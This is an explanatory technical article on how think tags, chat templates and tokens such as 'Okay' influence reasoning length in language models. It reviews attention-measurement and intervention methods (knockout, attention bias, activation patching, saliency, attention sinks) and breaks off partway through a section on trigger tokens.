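# Attention to special tokens and the control of reasoning length in language models

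## Think tags, chat templates and reasoning length

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate steps before giving an answer. OpenAI popularised the approach with its o1 model in 2024, and most language models released since can work this way. The intermediate text may run to tens of thousands of tokens (the units in which a model reads and writes), which makes it slow and expensive to generate, so developers and users want to control its length. Many open models enclose the reasoning between an opening and a closing think tag, written as the word "think" in angle brackets, with a slash before the word in the closing tag.

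These tags, the newlines beside them and the first word of the reasoning strongly influence how long a model reasons. Several research groups trace that influence to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when computing the next one. It is less clear whether attention causes the effect or only accompanies it, and whether anyone could use it to set reasoning length reliably. These experiments require access to a model's internals. Most have used models of about 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

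### Tokens and templates

A token is often a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba used in many of the experiments, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model writes one token at a time, using all the text so far to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software around it draws one of them, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The architecture does not distinguish tokens that the model wrote from tokens that somebody else inserted, so a developer can pre-fill the start of a reply and the model continues from there.

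Most tokens in a model's vocabulary represent ordinary text, but special tokens mark structure, such as the start of a turn or the start of the reasoning. Qwen3's closing think tag is a single token of this kind. On the Qwen3-8B model card, Qwen lists its ID as 151668, the last entry in a vocabulary numbered from zero.

The software, not the user, inserts these tokens using a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens and newlines that it wraps around the user's message. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) compares the template to a translator between a human-readable conversation and the format that the model expects. Qwen3 is a hybrid model, which can answer with a written reasoning phase (Think mode) or without one (No-Think mode), and the template selects the mode.

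| Part of the text | Think mode | No-Think mode |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn | start marker, question, end marker | the same |
| Start of the reply | start marker, the word "assistant", newline | the same |
| Added by the template | nothing | opening think tag, blank line, closing think tag, blank line |
| Written by the model | opening think tag, reasoning, closing think tag, answer | answer |

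Each blank line is one token, so the two prompts differ only in the four tokens of this empty think block. If the same question gets a shorter reply in No-Think mode, those four tokens caused the difference. The No-Think reply still contains some reasoning.

The models learned the block's effect in training. In a stage called Thinking Mode Fusion, the Qwen team fine-tuned its flagship models on a mixture of examples with reasoning and examples with an empty block. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* explains that including the empty block keeps the format consistent and lets developers prevent thinking by adding the block themselves. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) recounts that the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then acquired both modes by distillation, or training on the flagships' outputs. Users can also type a "no think" flag into their message. In that case, the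 template adds nothing and the model writes the empty block itself.

In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, a 2026 overview of these methods, Raschka calls the tags cosmetic for reasoning ability, since a developer could train the same model without them, or with different delimiters, and probably get similar benchmark scores. The tags can still have a large effect on behaviour. Once training has associated a token with long or short replies, inserting that token can produce a reply of that kind, even if the choice of token was arbitrary.

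According to the model card of DeepSeek-V3.1, another hybrid model, its thinking prompt ends with the opening think tag and its non-thinking prompt ends with the closing one. A non-thinking reply therefore begins with a closing tag that has no matching opening tag and no blank lines around it, so a finding about the blank lines in Qwen3's empty block has no direct counterpart in DeepSeek-V3.1. Raschka describes the same arrangement in GLM-5. Qwen's earlier QwQ model had no switch, since its template always supplied the opening tag and a newline.

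The format has changed even within the Qwen family. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared the official thinking-off prompt with a thinking prompt whose reasoning block the experimenters closed immediately. The two prompts are identical in the Qwen3.5 models. The empty block is only part of the difference between modes in Qwen3.8-27B, which has an additional line that sets the reasoning effort, and in Google's Gemma 4, which has a separate thinking flag. In models with such additions, closing the block immediately gave accuracy 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on images and video than using the official thinking-off prompt.

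### What length measures

Each reasoning token requires another run of the model, so time and cost grow with length. Commercial providers also charge more for output than for input. For example, OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists an output price five times the input price.

Longer reasoning often raises accuracy. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped Qwen3-14B at fixed points in its reasoning and recorded its top answer at each. On 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, it scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. When left to finish by itself, it scored 76.8%, only 0.2 points higher than at 8,192 tokens.

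How much a model gains from longer reasoning depends on the task. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, in which longer reasoning helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but helped little with simple factual questions and sometimes made the answers worse. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a bomb game that tests how well teams of models coordinate, the success rate of Qwen-3.8-Flash rose from 20.4% with thinking off to 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. The capped reasoning cut timeouts from 75 to 41 but raised wrong actions from 97 to 109, so a moderate amount of reasoning got more teams to act without making their actions more accurate.

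Reasoning length, the number of tokens a model writes before its answer, is the usual proxy for how deeply the model reasons. It is easy to count and can be compared across experiments on the same model. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists token counts and accuracy as the two primary metrics. However, length can be a misleading measure of depth in several ways.

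Much of a long trace may be repetition. *ThinkSwitcher* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a complex-number problem that a model solved correctly in 7,591 tokens with full reasoning and in 1,085 without. In the long trace, the model reached the correct answer, 540, then tried another method and rechecked the arithmetic. Zhu and Li describe a measure of this called outcome efficiency, the share of tokens the model needed to first reach the correct answer.

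Reasoning length also doesn't measure what the reasoning contains. When Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B equally long reasoning taken from a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points. Reasoning length can also miss some of the reasoning, because a model that skips its reasoning block may work through the problem in the answering phase, after the closing think tag. An intervention that empties the block can then look more effective than it was. Careful experiments therefore report accuracy and the length of the whole reply alongside the reasoning length.

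### Existing ways to set the length

The bluntest method is a token cap. When the reasoning reaches a limit, the software inserts the closing think tag to make the model answer, though the model may keep reasoning anyway. Qwen3's version first adds a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* notes that nobody trained the model to answer from unfinished reasoning; the ability emerged once it had learned both thinking and non-thinking modes. Some small models need a cap to be usable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B that, on a noticeable share of prompts, never wrote the closing tag and reasoned until they ran out of available tokens. Its evaluators set a limit of 32,000 tokens.

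Stating a token limit in the prompt controls reasoning length much less than enforcing one. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B its token limit and asked it to be concise, its reasoning became 12 to 17% shorter. The size of the limit had little effect, since raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length on a set of graduate-level science questions only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

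Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*, using a 32-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples. To shorten the reasoning, they appended the closing marker. To lengthen it, they blocked that marker whenever the model was about to produce it and appended the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, recounts and finds three. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems solved. The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops.

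*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a new token and trained that token's internal representation. The trained token raised accuracy more than "Wait" did in cases where "Wait" already helped, but gave no significant benefit where "Wait" did not help.

Muennighoff and colleagues also proposed a measure of control, which is useful for judging any method of this kind. For a set of evaluation runs *A*, with *a* the number of reasoning tokens in a run and *a*<sub>min</sub> and *a*<sub>max</sub> the limits fixed beforehand,

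Control = (1/|*A*|) · (number of runs in *A* with *a*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *a* ≤ *a*<sub>max</sub>).

Budget forcing scores 100%. This is nearly guaranteed because the software itself cuts the reasoning off, so readers need to consider the measure together with accuracy.

A third approach works before the reasoning starts. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, pre-filled the reasoning block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", and closed it. They called the method NoThinking and tested it mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with no official No-Think mode. NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than normal reasoning. With both methods held to about 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% on the AMC 2023 mathematics problems against 28.9% for normal reasoning, which the limit often cut off midway. At around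 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning scored higher on single attempts. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the prompt barely reduced the token count, presumably because the model reasoned after the closing tag. *AdaptThink* (2025) simplified the method by forcing the closing think tag as the first token of the reply, and then trained models to choose between normal reasoning and NoThinking according to the difficulty of the question.

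The text inside the think block can matter, as can whether the block is closed. Liang and colleagues found that both an empty block and one containing the remark "This problem appears straightforward." led to much shorter replies in models that had not been trained to switch modes this way. They describe the loss of accuracy on complex problems as moderate, but it seems larger than that. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, switching from long to short replies lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 51.7% to 20.8%. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the score fell only from 93.0% to 87.5%, and replies used 257 tokens instead of 1,672. To address the loss, Liang and colleagues added a small network that predicts how often each mode would succeed on a given question and picks the long mode only if its predicted advantage exceeds a threshold. Models may differ in how reliably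 they respond to such cues. Zhu and Li cite studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning after an instruction to skip it, while models fine-tuned on examples complied. The popular DeepSeek distillations belong to the group that complied.

Developers can also train length control into the model. During reinforcement learning they reward correct answers and charge for length. For Kimi K3, as Raschka reports, Moonshot estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple checkable tasks a correct answer within the budget earned +1, a wrong one 0, and any answer that overran it −1. Lowering the budget step by step produced models for different levels of effort, which Moonshot then distilled into one. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a requested effort *e* between 0 and 1 in the prompt and a cost per token that depended on it. The company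 has not published the formula, but the idea amounts to

reward ≈ correctness − λ(*e*) · (number of tokens),

where the cost λ(*e*) falls as the requested effort rises.

Most users in late 2026 encounter length control as such effort settings. GPT-6 Astra offers five levels, from "low" to "max", and OpenAI adds a "none" level for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic's *Effort* documents a similar parameter for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, among others. Named levels have been replacing explicit token counts. Anthropic replaced token budgets with effort levels in Claude Opus 4.6, and Docker's comparison of providers lists a token count for Google's Gemini 2.5 but named levels for Gemini 3.

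An effort level is a looser instruction than a token count. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* describes Claude's effort levels as soft guidance. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, they affect how many files Claude reads and how much checking it does, as well as how long it reasons. Little has been published about how these settings work inside closed models. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the level is a line of text in the system prompt, so the control again begins with a few tokens near the start of the context.

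### Four claims about attention

All of these methods change the text or the training. Steering attention would instead change how strongly later tokens attend to a token already in the text. Arguments for doing this tend to conflate four claims that need different evidence.

1. **Attention to a token accompanies a mode.** Measuring attention in Think and No-Think replies is enough to establish this. The attention might still be a by-product of a choice that the model makes elsewhere.
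2. **Removing that attention changes the mode.** Here researchers have to intervene, blocking attention to the token while leaving the text as it is, and check whether replies become longer or shorter.
3. **Increasing that attention changes the mode.** This does not follow from a successful removal. A model may need to read a token in order to stay in a mode, and yet read it no differently when the attention grows.
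4. **Attention works as a dial for length.** Graded changes in attention would have to give graded and predictable changes in reasoning length, on questions of varying difficulty and without spoiling the answers. An intervention that flips a model between long and short replies is a switch, and could satisfy the claims about removing and increasing attention without offering any setting in between.

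## Measuring and changing attention to one token

Testing these claims means reading numbers out of a running model or overwriting them. The arithmetic is simple, but measurement involves several choices, some of which can make an unimportant token look important.

### How a head weighs earlier tokens

The models in these experiments are transformers, which keep a vector, called the residual stream, for every position in the text. Each layer adds to this vector. Part of what it adds comes from its attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, 32 in each of its 36 layers (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*).

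A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position and the key at an earlier one determine how well the two match. The value is what the head copies. For a query at position *i* and a key at position *j*, the attention logit is

*s*<sub>ij</sub> = **q**<sub>i</sub> · **k**<sub>j</sub> / √*d*,

where *d* is the number of entries in a key. The softmax turns these logits into attention weights,

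*A*<sub>ij</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>m≤i</sub> exp(*s*<sub>im</sub>),

and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values,

**o**<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j≤i</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub> **v**<sub>j</sub>.

The sums stop at *i* because a causal mask hides later positions. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for a given *i* add up to 1. Another matrix converts the output into a form the model can add to the residual stream.

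Suppose a head with *d* = 4 can read only three tokens: a closing think tag, the word "seven" and the current token. If the query's dot products with their keys are 4, 2 and 0, dividing by √4 gives logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Weight | Value vector | Length of weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing think tag | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | 0.07 |
| "seven" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 2) | 0.49 |
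| Current token | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | 0.13 |

The output is (0.16, 0.58). The tag receives two-thirds of the attention but contributes less to the output than either of the other tokens, because its value vector is so short.

In a real model, the value at the tag's position depends on earlier text as well as on the tag itself. By the middle layers, heads in lower layers have copied information from the question and the reasoning to that position, so a middle-layer head that attends to it may be picking up a summary of that text.

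### Choices in a measurement

"Attention to the closing think tag" usually means how much later tokens attend to the tag, but some experiments instead measure how much the tag's own position attends to earlier tokens. In a grid of one head's attention weights, with a row for each reading position and a column for each position read, the first measurement is the tag's column and the second is its row. The column is evidence about whether the answer depends on the tag, and the row is evidence about whether the tag's position collects information from the reasoning. A row always sums to 1, while the column's sum can range from almost 0 to nearly the number of tokens after the tag.

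*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured attention both to and from tokens in Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without reasoning training, as it solved grade-school mathematics problems. The paper ranked heads by how far back they attend on average and took, for example, the top and bottom 30% as the long-range and short-range groups. For the long-range group, it measured the average attention that a token receives from later tokens within a set distance. For the short-range group, it measured how far back each token attends, up to a maximum distance. The long-range heads repeatedly attended to a few tokens, such as definitions and intermediate results. The short-range heads attended mostly to neighbouring words, but further back at the start of a new phrase.

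Averaging all the heads together would have blurred these two patterns, and it can also hide a small group of heads. Suppose that 6 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B give a token 25% of their attention and the rest give it 0.1%. The average is 0.23%, which looks negligible, although those six heads may be the ones that matter. The empty think block is a similar case, since only a few heads attend to it strongly. Looking at single heads has the opposite risk, because a researcher with more than a thousand to choose from can usually find one that fits the hypothesis. The chosen head should therefore be tested on text that wasn't used to select it.

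Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, averaged over all layers and heads. To express how much a token stands out, they then divided its attention by the average attention on the other tokens in the prompt:

ratio = attention on the token / average attention on the other prompt tokens.

In Qwen3-8B they found ratios between about 2 and 5 for the tokens they believe set the mode. A ratio is easier to interpret than a raw weight such as 0.4%, but it depends on the length of the prompt. Suppose a token receives 5% of the attention, the other prompt tokens share 50%, and the model's reply gets the remaining 45%. If there are 100 other tokens in the prompt, their average is 0.5% and the ratio is 10. If there are 20, their average is 2.5% and the ratio is 2, even though the token still receives 5%. Ratios can therefore be compared between two modes on the same question, because their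 prompts differ by only a few tokens, but not between short arithmetic questions and long science questions.

The ratio is also sensitive to which tokens count as "other". If one of the 100 other tokens takes 40% of the attention, and the remaining 99 share 10%, leaving out that one token raises the ratio from 10 to about 50. Tokens that take such a large share of the attention are common in language models (see the next part).

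The average raw attention weight on a prompt token tends to fall as a reply grows, because each new token divides its attention among more positions. Think replies are several times longer than No-Think replies, so a lower average in Think mode might reflect only the difference in length. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model over the same stored replies under each condition, using up to 2,048 tokens of each reply.

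### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention although it carries little information relevant to the tokens that attend to it. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the first token often gets the largest attention weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Other sinks include delimiters and words with little meaning. In a translation model studied in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), the sinks were language tags and punctuation, wherever they appeared in the sentence.

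A common explanation is that a head's softmax weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the model learns to put the surplus on a token whose value has little effect. This effectively switches the head off for that position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a few early layers that give certain tokens extremely large activations, which normalisation then turns into nearly the same vector. The keys of these tokens are therefore almost identical across prompts, and any head whose queries align with that fixed key will attend to them whatever the text is about.

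Even an ordinary token can become a sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), researchers forced the token at position 16 in Llama-2-7B to attend only to itself. Its score on a measure of sink behaviour rose from 0.009 to 0.925, while the next token's score stayed below 0.01. The effect nearly vanished under a stricter sink threshold, so the token was a moderate sink compared with the first token.

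Sinks can also appear in the middle of the reasoning. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) documents three in DeepSeek-14B on a competition problem, at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. They looked like ordinary tokens until layer 22, after which their keys and values shrank, as the first token's do. A map of attention from the upper layers would show repeated attention to these three positions, which a reader might mistake for turning points in the argument.

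Su and colleagues describe a test for sinks that requires the total attention a token receives to exceed the average across all tokens by a set factor, which one study put at 1,000. This test depends on text length in the same way as the ratio above. The attention weights from each position add up to 1, so the average token receives a total of exactly 1, and no token in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens can receive more than 1,000.

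As Su and colleagues stress, high attention alone does not make a token a sink; what the token contributes also matters. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector that a head adds, as in the last column of the example. They applied this to BERT, an older language model that marks the end of each passage with a separator token. Earlier researchers had found that the separator receives very large weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the separator's transformed value tended to be small where its weight was large. The rank correlation between the weight and the size of the transformed value was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words.

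Think tags and the newlines around them are structural tokens too, and may well act as sinks in some heads. The translation study recommends filtering out sinks before analysing attention, but that doesn't help researchers studying the tags themselves. A think tag can also carry real information, since training has tied it to a mode. Measuring the length of the vector a tag contributes helps distinguish this from sink behaviour, though a short vector may still matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

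Removing a sink that contributes almost nothing to the output can still have a large effect, because the weights on the other tokens have to grow. In the example, the tag contributes very little, but removing it raises the weight on "seven" from 0.24 to 0.73 and changes the output from (0.16, 0.58) to (0.27, 1.73).

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention became a popular way to explain models' predictions before anyone had tested whether it could explain them. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that it could not. They studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. In one example, a negative film review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". They could move that attention to different words, including "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01, where 0 is negative. Shuffling the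 weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that if such different patterns give the same prediction, a heatmap of the original pattern does not show why the model made it. The weights also agreed only modestly with other measures of a word's importance.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted the largest attention weight and rescaled the rest. On four datasets, this left the model's decision unchanged in at least 84% of cases. But the largest weight usually mattered more than a randomly chosen one, so they concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

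In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the attention weights as independent of the rest of the model. A trained model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with everything else, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, because attention gives "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

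They also questioned the test cases. When they made all the attention weights equal, accuracy on one news dataset, measured by F1 score, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed attention there. As a more direct test, they gave the learned weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently. The learned weights evidently contained useful information about which words matter.

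The two sides were partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace showed that one cannot infer the cause of a prediction from an attention heatmap, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights are not arbitrary. A summary in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either position.

Interventions have since shown, in some particular cases, which measured patterns a model uses and which it does not. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the model must find the opening bracket that matches each closing one. The second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the right bracket. Blocking that one connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage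 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection, so the models clearly relied on that attention. The same models also contained readable information about how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing it made almost no difference, which shows that a model can contain information without using it.

Other results show that a high average attention weight is poor evidence of influence. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a certain word and compared the cases where it complied with those where it failed. Average attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model complied and 0.011 when it failed, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five interventions on 36 matched cases. The one that received the most attention had no effect on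 behaviour, and the only one with an effect received less. Both studies averaged over heads, so they could have missed a difference confined to a few heads.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout sets chosen weights to zero and rescales the remaining weights so they add up to 1 again. In practice, the researcher sets the chosen logits to minus infinity before the softmax. A logit of 0 would not work, since the current token in the example has a logit of 0 and still receives 9% of the attention. The blocked token stays in the text, so knockout can separate the effect of attending to a token from the effect of having it in the prompt.

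Zhu and colleagues used knockout on the empty think block by stopping tokens in the reply from attending to the block's four tokens. They did this first in all heads, then only in the heads that attend to the block most. As a control, they did the same in an equal number of randomly chosen heads and averaged the result over five draws. This control is essential because any large enough change to a network will alter its output.

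If knockout has a clear effect in the chosen heads and none in the random ones, that is good evidence that the model depends on the connection, which is the second of the four claims above. It does not show what the connection carries, and part of the effect could come from attention moving to other tokens, as in the sink example. It helps to compare the result with a run in which the token is absent from the text, as Zhu and colleagues also did. If knockout and deleting the token leave the model in the same state, random damage is an unlikely explanation.

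A knockout with no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may have another route to the same information. For example, if a head has already copied the content of a closing think tag to the newline after it, blocking attention to the tag leaves the copy in place. Blocking attention from the reply also cannot change the prediction of the reply's first token, because the model makes that prediction at the last position of the prompt, which in No-Think mode is part of the empty block. Zhu and colleagues therefore left the first token out of their comparison of next-token probabilities.

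### Attention bias

An attention bias adds a constant α to the logit of one token, so that later tokens attend to it more if α is positive and less if it is negative. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, applied one to a closing think tag that they had inserted to end the reasoning early. If the tag is at position *I*, the new logit is

*s̃*<sub>iI</sub> = *s*<sub>iI</sub> + α for every later position *i*,

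in all layers and heads, while the logits of other tokens stay as they are.

The effect on the weight follows from the softmax. Let *E* be the exponential of the token's original logit and *R* the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens. The original weight is *w* = *E*/(*E* + *R*). Adding α to the logit multiplies *E* by e<sup>α</sup>, so the new weight is

*w*′ = *E*e<sup>α</sup> / (*E*e<sup>α</sup> + *R*).

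Dividing the top and bottom by *E* + *R* gives

*w*′ = *w*e<sup>α</sup> / (1 − *w* + *w*e<sup>α</sup>).

An attention weight of 0.02 becomes 0.13 at α = 2 and 0.53 at α = 4. Koh and colleagues used α = 2 for most models and α = 4 for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, so their interventions were large.

| Original weight | α = −4 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.7% | 5% |
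| 2% | 0.04% | 13% | 53% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 65% | 93% |

The effect of a given α depends on how much a head already attends to the tag. At α = 4, a head that barely attended to the tag still barely does, while a head that gave it a fifth of its attention now gives it almost all. The effect may also fade as the reply gets longer. If the original weight falls from 2% to 0.1% because there are more tokens to attend to, the biased weight falls from 53% to 5%. Using α to control reasoning length would require dealing with both problems.

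The formula describes one head whose other logits stay fixed. If a bias is added in every layer, changes in the lower layers alter the queries and keys in the higher ones, so the final weights will differ from those in the table. Knockout is the limit as α goes to minus infinity. Repeating a token in the text doubles its odds of receiving attention if both copies have the same key, and this corresponds to α = ln 2, or about 0.69.

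A positive bias tests the third claim, that increasing the attention changes the mode. The bias can change the mode for an unintended reason, because it also reduces attention to every other token. At α = 4 and an original weight of 2%, the weights on all other tokens fall by about half, and a model might stop reasoning because it can no longer use its reasoning properly. Koh and colleagues checked for this by applying the same bias to three other positions: the opening think tag, the token just before the inserted tag and the token ten places before it. They also regenerated each answer from the same reasoning with and without the bias, so differences in the reasoning could not affect the comparison. They tried a range of values for α, which is a first step towards testing the fourth claim, but graded control of reasoning length would require a bias that acts before the reasoning ends.

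Even a well-controlled bias shows only what happens when attention is stronger than normal, not whether the model ordinarily controls reasoning length by varying this attention. Weak attention could make some replies long while others run long for different reasons.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. Sharma and colleagues ran their bracket model on a correct string and a corrupted one, then copied activity from the correct run into the corrupted run, one stage at a time. Accuracy did not recover at all when they copied activity before the second layer's attention, but it recovered fully when they copied activity just after. The attention in that layer therefore completed the retrieval. After knockout had shown that the connection was necessary, patching showed that its result was sufficient for the right answer.

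Patching also works between two versions of a model. Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models before and after further training. They ran both versions on the same text, then replaced the output of one head in the original model with the output of the same head in the further-trained model. They repeated this for each head to find which ones could account for the change. They ranked the heads on 30 replies and confirmed the ranking on 60 others. Summing the scores of individual heads does not give their combined effect, because one head may act through another or duplicate its effect.

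A head's output depends on both where the head attends and what it copies from there, so patching the output can't separate the two. If a head attends to the closing think tag equally in both runs but the tag's value vector differs, patching would show an effect even though no attention weight had changed. To attribute the effect to attention, a researcher would have to patch the attention weights alone or combine patching with a knockout. The two runs also need to match position by position, which is awkward when one prompt is longer than the other.

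### Saliency and measures of difference

Running a separate knockout for every connection in a large model is slow. Gradient-based saliency estimates all the effects at once by asking how much an output would change if each weight changed slightly. For an output *L*, such as the log-probability of a closing think tag, a common score is

saliency<sub>ij</sub> = |*A*<sub>ij</sub> · ∂*L*/∂*A*<sub>ij</sub>|.

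The gradient ∂*L*/∂*A*<sub>ij</sub> measures how sensitive *L* is to the attention weight *A*<sub>ij</sub>, and multiplying it by the weight approximates the effect of reducing the weight to zero. A sink with a large weight but little influence should get a low score. Serrano and Smith tested rankings of this kind by removing the highest-ranked items first until the model changed its decision. In 10 of their 16 models with context-reading encoders, ranking by gradient alone needed fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the cases.

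Saliency is an estimate, and it can be wrong when the response to a change is strongly nonlinear, as the softmax is for large changes. It also depends on which output the researcher chose. Reasoning length depends on thousands of sampled tokens and has no simple gradient, so researchers must use a substitute, such as the probability of the next token. They can start by knocking out the connections with the highest saliency scores.

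Several experiments measure how far an intervention moves the model's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), measures how badly the distribution *q* predicts outcomes that follow *p*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, which makes it symmetric and keeps it finite.

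Zhu and colleagues turned the KL divergence into a percentage. With *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>N</sub> for the next-token distributions in Think and No-Think mode, and *p*<sub>X</sub> for No-Think mode under an intervention, they computed

*R*<sub>KL</sub> = 1 − KL(*p*<sub>T</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>X</sub>) / KL(*p*<sub>T</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>N</sub>).

A result of 0% means the intervention brought the model's predictions no closer to those in Think mode, and 100% means they match. Because the model was reading stored replies, even a result of 100% would not show how many tokens it would write on its own.

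## The word "Okay" and the newline after the closing think tag

Reasoning models tend to begin their reasoning in the same way, and DeepSeek's and Qwen's usually start with "Okay" or "Alright". Much of the public training data for reasoning consists of text that these models wrote, so developers who fine-tune on it pass the habit on to their own models. Yang and colleagues suspected that models had overfitted to such openings so strongly that one or two tokens could switch them between long and short replies. They identified two of these trigger tokens in a study that appeared in January 2026 and then in the Findings of ACL 2026. In their account, "Okay" starts the reasoning, and the blank line after the closing think tag suppresses it.

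### Five ways to open a reply

Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B five different openings and measured how much the generated tokens attended to each token in the opening. They also tested accuracy on MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics problems), the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2024, and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). As a sign of reasoning, they counted reflection words such as "wait", which often accompany checking or revising.

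The table gives accuracy, with the number of reflection words in brackets. Each count is the total for a whole benchmark, so counts can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Format | Opening of the reply | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Think | empty think block | 83.2% (2,082) | 21.3% (447) | 37.5% (459) |
| No-Think plus "Okay" | empty think block, "Okay" | 92.3% (33,724) | 55.3% (19,360) | 47.3% (56,177) |
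| "Okay" without a think tag | blank line, "Okay" | 94.1% (80,272) | 72.7% (40,407) | 59.3% (71,914) |
| "Okay" after a different tag | the word "reason" in angle brackets, newline, "Okay" | 94.0% (81,075) | 72.7% (38,067) | 56.6% (66,105) |
| Think | opening think tag, newline, "Okay" | 94.6% (81,367) | 71.6% (40,342) | 60.9% (71,817) |

The attention measurements fit the hypothesis. "Okay" received the most attention in all four formats that contained it, and the blank line after the closing tag received the most in No-Think mode. The blank line received 5.27 times the average attention of the other prompt tokens in No-Think mode, and "Okay" received 3.18 times the average in Think mode. When a prompt contained both, the ratios were 3.08 for the blank line and 2.10 for "Okay".

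These figures may reflect position, because in each of the five formats the most attended token was also the last token of the opening, and later tokens might attend to that position whatever word is there. A good control would measure attention on a last word that leaves the mode unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested such a word, "We", but reported only its effect on the replies. The ratios for the combined prompt are evidence that position isn't the whole explanation, since the blank line kept a ratio of 3.08 even with another tag and "Okay" between it and the generated text. But blank lines are also plausible attention sinks, and the ratios don't show how much the blank line or "Okay" contributes to a head's output.

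The accuracy figures are stronger evidence, but they measure the effect of the tokens rather than of the attention. Adding the single token "Okay" after the empty think block in the No-Think prompt raised accuracy on AIME from 21.3% to 55.3%.

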